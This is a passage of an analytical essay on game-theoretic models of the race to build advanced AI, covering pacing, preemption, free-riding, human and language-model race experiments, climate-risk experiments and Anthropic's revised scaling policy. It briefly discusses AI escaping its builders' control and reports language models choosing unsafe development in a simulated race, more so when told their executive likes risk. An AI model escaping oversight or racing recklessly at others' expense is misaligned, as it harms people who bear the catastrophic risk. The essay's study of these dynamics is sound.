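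The essay also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, so racing is always the best response to racing and the game is never a game of chicken. In a reply to another comment, the author accepts that this changes if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe. Stopping could then be the best choice whatever the rival does, across a range of high risk levels.

### Firms that watch each other

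Companies revise their plans all the time, so a single choice between racing and stopping is a crude model of their behavior. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g, which is below the firms' top speed.

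A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, so a firm that pauses there is still in danger until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits of

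e^(αA − βB)

where α is larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by less, so both earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under racing, both firms go at full speed forever. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold rise at the same rate as safety, which involves no risk at all. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader waits for it when waiting pays. The result depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing one:

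- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. Below it, both firms earn more by racing, so in terms of profits the game is a deadlock. Everyone else may prefer that the firms pace. Racing forever makes a disaster certain eventually, and the firms accept that only because they care less about distant profits than about early ones. In the model, they also count only their own lost profits as a cost of disaster.

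The middle region is a stag hunt. Both firms would earn more by pacing, and they can sustain it if each expects the other to race forever after any breach. But neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. They set the effective hazard at 0.9. A firm with a small lead keeps to the threshold until its rival, which races throughout, catches up. The leader gains a short safe period but loses its lead, and it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial rate of profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

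Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows. This result doesn't extend to a firm that is level with its rival. Danger in the model depends only on the most capable firm, so if one of two equal firms stops, the other still takes the frontier just as far above the threshold. Another result supports stopping alone somewhat better. If safety advances at more than half the firms' top speed and the firms discount the future steeply enough, the rival's own wish to stay in business gives a firm that pauses some protection.

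Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patience all favour pacing. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capabilities. A pacing plan that would have worked earlier can also fail once capabilities are far above the threshold. The leader then races forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and still leave it exposed for a long time.

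None of the three regions is a prisoner's dilemma, because the firms see each other's progress immediately. A firm that breaks the pace has no time to build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh model secrecy by supposing that each firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag, until it deploys them. A firm can then race unobserved for the whole lag and keep the lead it has built. At low hazards, pacing is impossible even without a lag. Above the upper cutoff, it survives a lag of any length, and between these regions it survives only a short lag. If the lag is longer, the firms can't sustain pacing even though both would earn more from it, so they are effectively in a prisoner's dilemma.

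Firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater. With the profit figures from the example and a constant hazard, pacing survives a lag about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. When the hazard is near the lower cutoff, firms have little reason to keep to the pace, so even a small chance to cheat ends the pacing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, follow their unreleased work.

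### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, the finance scholar David Tan reaches almost the opposite conclusion about danger. Two players decide when to deploy human-level AI. Whoever goes first pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, and otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. In the simplest version the second player gets no share of the prize, so the payoffs are:

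first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

A player wants to go first if the upper line is larger. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels. This leaves πV > I, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision.

Suppose the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each player 300. Going first is better than coming second if the AI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the AI is worth more than 87.5. If it is worth 50, the first player expects to lose 30 and the second expects to lose 60, so both try to be the first to deploy an AI that each expects to be harmful. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 87.5 the "suicide region". If the cost of catastrophe doubles to 600, the bottom of the region stays at 12.5 and the top rises to 162.5.

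If a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the danger affects its choice again, but now encourages it to race. For example, a player might give its own AI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Going first would then reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth 30 if a catastrophe is a loss of 300. That is more than the deployment cost of 10, so the player would deploy even if its AI were commercially worthless. Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore gives such a player more reason to hurry.

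The algebra is correct, but it assumes that if a player waits, its rival will deploy. In the earlier example, this means comparing 100 with 60, each multiplied by the same chance of survival, and leaving out the 70 for both stopping. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the second line would be zero and D would matter a great deal. Tan makes this point about a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds its fire survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

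Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side should take its rival's acceleration for granted. According to Tan, this also explains the disagreement with Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose model for the think tank RAND lets the players choose before the race starts. In that model, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of moving first.

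In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see a rival slow down, respond to it, and start again later if it cheats. The firm that comes second also earns money. In Tan's model, players make one irreversible move for a prize they don't share. Tan assumes that AI becomes safer the longer safety research goes on, but a player who waits gets none of that extra safety, because the rival still deploys at the same moment and with the same risk.

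The industry currently looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, since several companies share the market and each can answer a rival's release with one of its own. Tan's assumptions would fit a final stage of the race in which one more step gave somebody a permanent lead, the situation Aschenbrenner has in mind. If such a stage is coming, the players should agree on restraint before anyone reaches it, because an agreement made once the danger is obvious may come too late to change what they want to do.

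### Two countries

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main premise of those who want the United States to race China, that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this premise makes the race far more dangerous than its supporters admit. A country that expected its rival to gain this advantage might attack the rival's data centres before the project was complete. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control. Even if the United States kept control of its AI, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to end American democracy.

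Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer that neither built it, so the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the country that cooperates. That would make cooperation best whatever the rival did, but the text shows that they don't mean this.)

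A country could choose to build something it considers a threat to humanity if it fears that a rival will build it otherwise. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If it regards these outcomes as equally bad, a government concerned with its own survival will build. But the 20 percent is only an estimate of what China will do, and any assurance that brought it below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

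Katzke and Futerman think that any non-negligible danger makes both countries prefer mutual restraint. That is too strong in general, because in the earlier example a developer still wanted to race alone despite a 20 percent risk. It is more plausible for the purely defensive states they have in mind, which want security more than victory. Suppose such a state values a safe win at 75, barely more than the 70 it gets if both stop. If its rival stopped, it would race only if the risk were below about 7 percent.

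But a defensive state also fears its rival's victory. If it values that outcome at 0, the same as a catastrophe, and the risks are 20 and 30 percent, it should stop only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below 28 percent. In the stag hunt from the table, the threshold was 71 percent. It is easy to convince a frightened government that a mutual halt would be better than a race, but much harder to convince it to halt when its rival might not.

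Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how much two countries would have to fear a catastrophe before a moratorium served their own interests. They measure the cost of catastrophe, C, in multiples of the value of a safe win. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a country which wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing one. A country that pauses has none. If the countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything and small leads are usually decisive, their formulas give these results:

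- If C is below 1.6, each country should race whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each should do what the other does, as in a stag hunt.
- If C is above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does.

If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If the outcome is less predictable, so that a lead matters less, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2. Countries that don't know whether a sprint would succeed have less reason to attempt one.

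Countries with unequal capabilities can also end up in a situation that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Suppose both countries fear a catastrophe equally, and the stronger one would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the stronger country should pause even while the weaker one races, because it still has a good chance of winning. The weaker country should race, because cutting corners is its only realistic chance of winning.

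These thresholds look encouragingly low, since most people would presumably consider extinction more than nine times as bad as a national victory is good. But in the model, a country that pauses can still win the race. If the two countries are equally capable, it has an 18 percent chance of beating a rival that doesn't pause, and its victory carries no risk. That sounds more like very careful development than a moratorium. A country that stopped development entirely would have no chance of winning, so it would need a stronger reason to stop.

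Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of a catastrophe is growing. They cite open letters from researchers, polls in which about 60 percent of Americans say that AI threatens humanity, and the new government institutes for AI safety. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not how much their leaders would give up to avoid a catastrophe. Most of it also comes from the United States and its allies, while a moratorium is stable only if both sides fear a catastrophe. In their model, both countries have the same C, and Roussel and colleagues leave differences in belief for future work.

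### Is racing a failure at all?

According to Matthew Barnett, the labs share society's stakes but move fast because they see less danger than their critics do. If he is right, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, and society would gain little from a slower pace because the labs already want roughly what is best for everyone. Barnett adds that slowing down has incentive problems of its own, since everyone bears the burden of the delay while the politicians who impose it get the credit.

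In the example with two developers, Barnett would be right if the risks were small, as in the deadlock, where both developers are better off racing, or if it didn't matter much who won. A safe win by either developer is worth 160 to the two of them together, and both stopping is worth 140, so the pair benefits from one of them building only if the risk is below 12.5 percent. But a developer that considers only its own payoff will build alone at any risk up to 30 percent. If the rival's safe win were also worth 100 to a developer, the limit for the pair would rise to 30 percent, and private and shared interests would coincide. In Tan's model, too, the rush disappears if the second player gets half of the prize.

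So the argument is largely about how much of AI's value goes to whoever is first. Cures for diseases would eventually reach most people whichever company found them, but market leadership and military power would not. Another participant in the same discussion replied to Barnett that a company a few months behind might have to sell at a loss while its competitors earned 50 percent margins. Each lab may then accept a small addition to the risk its rivals have already created, and these additions accumulate.

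Barnett's argument is also weaker for disasters short of extinction. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that a company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so its victims bear the rest of the loss. A founder who would survive the disaster, and whose company could lose only what it is worth, has much less reason to be careful than one who would die.

Barnett proposed a test in 2025. Labs that felt trapped in the race should be lobbying for limits on everyone while going as fast as they could themselves, and Barnett knew of none that were. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei has since called for pacing the frontier, and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk have supported the idea. This counts against Barnett, since firms in a deadlock would have no reason to want a slower race. The evidence isn't conclusive, because endorsing an idea commits a firm to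 much less than lobbying for a specific binding limit, and some critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms from competition.

Labs also have a self-interested reason to want rules that apply to all of them. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who modelled the race with two co-authors, told the University of Chicago Harris School that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a common rule and still refuse to slow down alone.

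### What each side believes about the other

Everybody races in a prisoner's dilemma, in a deadlock, and in a stag hunt where coordination has failed, so the labs' speed isn't enough to tell which game they are in. The AI Impacts blog makes a similar point, that many people building AI quickly is "different from being in a game" where speed is the best selfish move. A 2023 essay in TIME lists some of the facts needed to tell the games apart, including how much a slower pace improves safety and whether coming second is a small loss or a major disaster. Nobody has measured these things, so each developer has to act on its own estimates.

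Both developers may race even if they estimate the risks differently. Suppose one puts the risk of killing everyone at 20 percent if one developer races and 30 percent if both do, while the other puts these risks at 40 and 50 percent. The optimist will race whatever the other does. If the pessimist knows this, it should race too, since by its own estimates racing is worth 40 and stopping is worth 36, even though it thinks the race has an even chance of killing everyone. One confident developer can therefore draw in a frightened one, although a developer that put the second risk at 60 percent would stop.

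A race can also begin without any optimists. Suppose both developers believe that the risks are 40 and 50 percent, so both would rather stop, but each thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the other is an optimist who will race regardless. In this stag hunt, a developer should stop only if that chance is below 71 percent, so both race even though they agree about the danger. Good evidence of each other's beliefs would be enough to stop them, without any penalty or other change in the payoffs.

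In chicken, the same suspicion would have the opposite effect. With risks of 20 and 50 percent, a developer should stop if it thinks there is more than a 56 percent chance that its rival will race. A developer can then gain by appearing reckless, because a rival that expects it to race will stop, whereas in a stag hunt that rival would race too. Each side therefore has to judge how dangerous its rival thinks AI is, as well as how dangerous AI is.

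Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether coordination is as hard as people suppose. She notes that four of the people who are apparently giving in to the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. If they mean it and fear a catastrophe much more than they want to win, they may well be in a stag hunt. To stop, each would then need to believe that the others would stop too. A developer that publicly calls the race a prisoner's dilemma makes that harder to believe, because it announces that it would race even if everyone else stopped.

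## Why does competition weaken safety, and who free-rides?

A developer that decides to keep building AI still has to decide how careful to be, and its rivals can make it less careful in two ways. In a race, it releases a model early because it might lose the lead if it spent another month testing. It can also free-ride when its rivals' safety work already protects everyone, because it then sees little reason to do more itself.

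Racing and free-riding lead developers to react in opposite ways when rivals slow down, though people often confuse the two. A developer that was racing can take the time to test its model properly, while a free-rider takes even fewer precautions than before.

Developers can free-ride on each other's safety work even when neither is in a hurry. Suppose two developers would each lose 100 in a catastrophe, and either can spend 10 on safety research and publish the results. One such programme would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 15 percent, and a second would cut it to 9 percent. If neither has started, a developer would spend 10 because it reduces its own expected loss by 15. If its rival is already funding a programme, a second would reduce its expected loss by only 6, so it wouldn't spend the money, even though the second programme would benefit the two developers by a combined 12,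 more than it costs.

Whether racing or free-riding is the bigger problem depends on the kind of safety work. Racing is the main threat to testing before release, because testing a model delays it and rivals can't use the results in place of testing their own. Free-riding is the bigger problem for published research, because anyone can copy a better training method. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, since whoever does it pays a large upfront cost and much of the benefit goes to others. The most likely free-riders are companies behind the frontier, which can adopt methods that the leaders paid to discover.

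A pause by only some developers invites both racing and free-riding. Suppose three of five developers stop for six months and publish safety research while they wait. The other two still compete with each other, and each now has a better chance of finishing first. They can also use the research without contributing to it. Juvshik describes both effects but calls the whole problem free-riding, which obscures the fact that the two need different remedies. A firm promise that the others will stay slow reassures a developer that was racing, but it doesn't make a free-rider contribute. Shared safety research helps the free-rider but doesn't remove the reason to race. Similarly, safety audits can lower the risk in Gan's model, but each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up.

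### Racing to the precipice

An early and much-cited model of racing comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which later appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the race has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, c, anywhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
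3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Only the winner builds anything, so the losers' precautions don't affect the outcome.

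In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own, which is worth e × s to the team. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

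s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent.

The derivation shows why extra teams make the race more dangerous. With another rival, a shortcut still improves a team's chances by ε/μ, but the team is less likely to win and so less likely to be the one whose recklessness causes the disaster. Hostility raises the risk by increasing the gain from winning. If hostility, e, falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with five teams drops from 80 to 60 percent, and the risk with two teams disappears.

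A higher μ means that skill matters more and shortcuts matter less, which always lowers the risk. The formulas give these risks when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

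Surprisingly, the race is safest when no one knows how capable any team is. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety, because it can hardly win otherwise. If all the capabilities are public, the danger depends on how close the two best teams are. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and e is 0.5, it can keep a safety level of 0.6 and still win. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to accept less than a 30 percent chance of success. The runner-up does at least as well by letting the leader win, because a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5 is worth 0.3. If the leader were only 0.1 ahead, its safety level would fall to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent.

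When enmity is low and capability matters little, however, publishing every team's capabilities can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, and with enmity (e) and the importance of capability (μ) both at 0.5, publishing lowers the risk from 78 to 67 percent. When teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win.

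Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information, since hidden capabilities make it harder for their firms to pace themselves. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team chooses only once, so knowing that the race is close gives it a reason to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can also use what they learn to check that nobody is cheating. Whether more openness helps therefore probably depends on whether the companies are trying to keep an agreement or just to win.

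Armstrong and colleagues' model includes racing but not free-riding. When one team takes more care, it falls behind, so its rivals become more likely to win and have more reason to make their own AI safe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. Both make sense if racing is the only problem, but neither would get anyone to pay for research that a rival has already published.

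### More firms with the same resources

Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model that taking care slows a team down. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give a more concrete basis for this trade-off in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where each firm has limited resources to divide between speed and safety. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.

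Even if the industry's total money and computing power stay the same, spreading them over more firms leads each firm to put a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda told the University of Chicago Harris School that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan's "suicide region" rests on much the same reasoning.

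More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety, but in a crowded market they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry, which is a problem for any plan to merge the developers and restrict their chips at the same time.

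In this model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This is a much more hopeful prediction than free-riding would give, but a company that can easily reverse its decision a month later will have trouble making its commitment convincing.

Competition can also improve safety, at least for some kinds of harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several firms that compete to sell products based on it. Competition generally makes those firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, presumably because safety helps them win customers from each other. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because the firms using the model and their customers get part of the value of its safety investment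 without paying for it.

Tsoy's examples of harm are toxic output, malicious use and misinformation. A business that worries about an abusive chatbot can buy a different one. But switching products doesn't protect anyone from another company's runaway AI, so competition for customers gives developers much less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

### People in a race

All these models assume that developers calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 participants online and paired them as rival companies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

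In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices also increased a player's own risk. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the pair's treatment, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. A setback wiped out everything the winner had earned. The loser faced no risk and kept its smaller earnings.

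Given the payoffs, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each over nine rounds. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent.

Participants often chose Unsafe even so. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. Nor could they predict a participant's choices from an earlier gambling task that measured willingness to take risks. They later added the 10 percent treatment, in which people did choose Unsafe somewhat more often. (One caption has this the wrong way round, but the statistics beneath it are clear.)

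The opponent's previous move seemed to matter more. When a participant had just played safely, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Racing predicts this pattern, whereas a free-rider would take less care after seeing the opponent take more. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others, which would make their members' choices look connected. In a regression that allows for this, the increase in the odds is about a third, just short of statistical significance.

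The effect in the paper's title is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were one step further behind had roughly a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe, a result that was only just significant. When the participant had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal. A new experiment that randomly assigned players to be ahead or behind would be much more convincing.

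A reckless player also risked only their own earnings. In a real race, most of the people in danger would have no part in the decision. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about how people react to a reckless rival, but none about how much they care when others would bear the loss.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with language models as players. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with the records of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Among the models, the rate ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were 22 and 33 percent.

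OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was closest to the human average, but averages were a poor guide to individual play. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play and found people in all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 record fell into two patterns that both began with a round in which both players chose Safe.

The opponent's last move best predicted the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. This is arguably more sensible than the human pattern, since people were no more careful at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent.

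Races with three, four and five players did not show the steady rise in danger that Armstrong and colleagues' model would suggest. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. The trials were small, and adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so the results are weak evidence either way.

Instructions made far more difference than the number of rivals. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If companies ever let AI agents make such decisions, the wording of the agents' instructions could matter more than the competition.

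Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model that was not among the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time. This is weak evidence about stronger models, but it is a good reason to run the same test before treating any model's moves as strategy.

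### Paying to avoid a shared catastrophe

Neither race experiment could produce free-riding, because no player's care protected anyone else. The most relevant evidence on free-riding comes from experiments about climate change. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, each person could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group collected €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the treatment.

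Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent.

A person who paid a fair share of the target, €20, had €20 left. If nobody in the group contributed, each member could expect to keep, on average, €4 at 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. At 10 percent risk, everyone was better off if nobody contributed, so the group's failure was closer to the deadlock described earlier than to free-riding. The failures at 90 percent are more troubling. Those groups came close to the target, and their members would have been far better off paying the little that was missing, but each could hope that somebody else would pay it.

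The players in this experiment had to give up half their money to remove the danger, so their choices don't show that people would ignore a 10 percent risk of an AI catastrophe. If each player had needed to give only €2, contributing would have left them with €38, more than the €36 they could expect from doing nothing. Developers in a race who invest in safety also risk losing their lead.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

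Milinski's groups knew exactly how much they needed. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when people are unsure. If the players knew the threshold for catastrophe, fear of crossing it turned the problem into a coordination game, like the stag hunt, and made cooperation almost certain. This held even if nobody knew how bad the catastrophe would be. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know where the threshold was.

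Suppose ten players will each lose 15 if their total effort falls below a threshold, and each unit of effort costs 1. If everyone knows that the threshold is 150, and the group is about to reach exactly that, a player who holds back one unit saves 1 but loses 15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Holding back one unit then raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The player saves 1, while expected losses rise by 0.15 for the player and 1.5 for the whole group. Each player therefore has a reason to hold back, and disaster becomes more likely as they do.

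With these numbers, holding back becomes worthwhile once the range of possible thresholds is wider than 15 units. In a later experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether such a dividing line exists and found that it does. Cooperation was highly sensitive to uncertainty near the line, succeeding when the uncertainty was small and failing when it was large.

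The small number of AI developers helps here. If three players shared the same total loss of 150, each would lose 50, and they would keep contributing until the range was wider than 50 units. But probably no one can locate the danger in AI even that precisely. Researchers disagree about how capable a model must be before it can escape human control, and about how much safety work would prevent that, so a developer can always tell itself that one more training run is probably fine.

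*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) notes that players cooperate more when they know a threshold exists somewhere than when damage grows without one. Warnings about a point of no return in AI could therefore encourage some restraint even if nobody can say where that point is. Better measurements of dangerous capabilities could do more, but a modest improvement might change very little if it doesn't narrow the range of possible thresholds enough to cross the dividing line.

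In other ways, the climate experiments probably make cooperation look easier than it would be in AI. Players gained nothing by getting ahead of each other, so they had a reason to free-ride but not to race. Their contributions also added up, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one. A careful AI developer can publish its safety methods, but it can't do a rival's testing or make the rival use those methods.

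Communication helps mainly with people who were already willing to contribute. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), players who could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects did better, even in culturally mixed groups. Cooperative players kept contributing for longer after their group had fallen behind, while committed free-riders ignored the messages. A large group can make up for a few free-riders, but a handful of frontier developers might not be able to.

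## What happened when developers tried to hold back?

Frontier developers have promised since 2023 to hold back under certain conditions, and in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important training. If competition makes it impossible for one company to hold back alone, we would expect companies to have dropped these promises as soon as keeping them became a disadvantage. Anthropic did drop one, citing competition among its reasons. OpenAI accepted real disadvantages, but only for short periods.

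### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level of danger. This commitment applied regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic defined the nearer levels in detail but left the higher ones mostly undefined.

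In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) recalled hoping that the policy would require its own staff to build safeguards in time, and that other companies would join a "race to the top". The higher levels might require more than one company could manage, but Anthropic hoped that by then governments would have seen the danger and stepped in.

Within months of Anthropic's original safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic also built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated that level of protection in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost, and some companies later added comparable filters. So one company's restraint can spread, at least when others can copy it without falling behind, as they can with a filter but not with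 a pause.

Other hopes failed. Anthropic found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And the highest levels might require security that no company can achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes RAND's top security standard as "currently not possible". Under the old promise, a company that reached that level would have had to stop until it could meet the standard.

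On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It makes the displacement argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

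Anthropic never paused. It withdrew its promise to do so because it expected rivals to overtake it, a forecast made by a company that profits from continuing. Whether the forecast justifies the change depends on how likely Anthropic is to be first and how much more dangerous its rivals are, and Anthropic gave no figure for either in its explanation.

### What replaced it

Anthropic now keeps two lists of safeguards. The first covers what it plans to do whatever other companies do, including maintaining its existing protections against weapons misuse. The second covers measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

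Anthropic also has to publish a risk report every three to six months. Suppose it concludes that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, but wants to continue partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway. It must then describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to get governments to act. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

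In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. "Highly capable" models here are roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This obligation lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
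- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make the same argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay if necessary.
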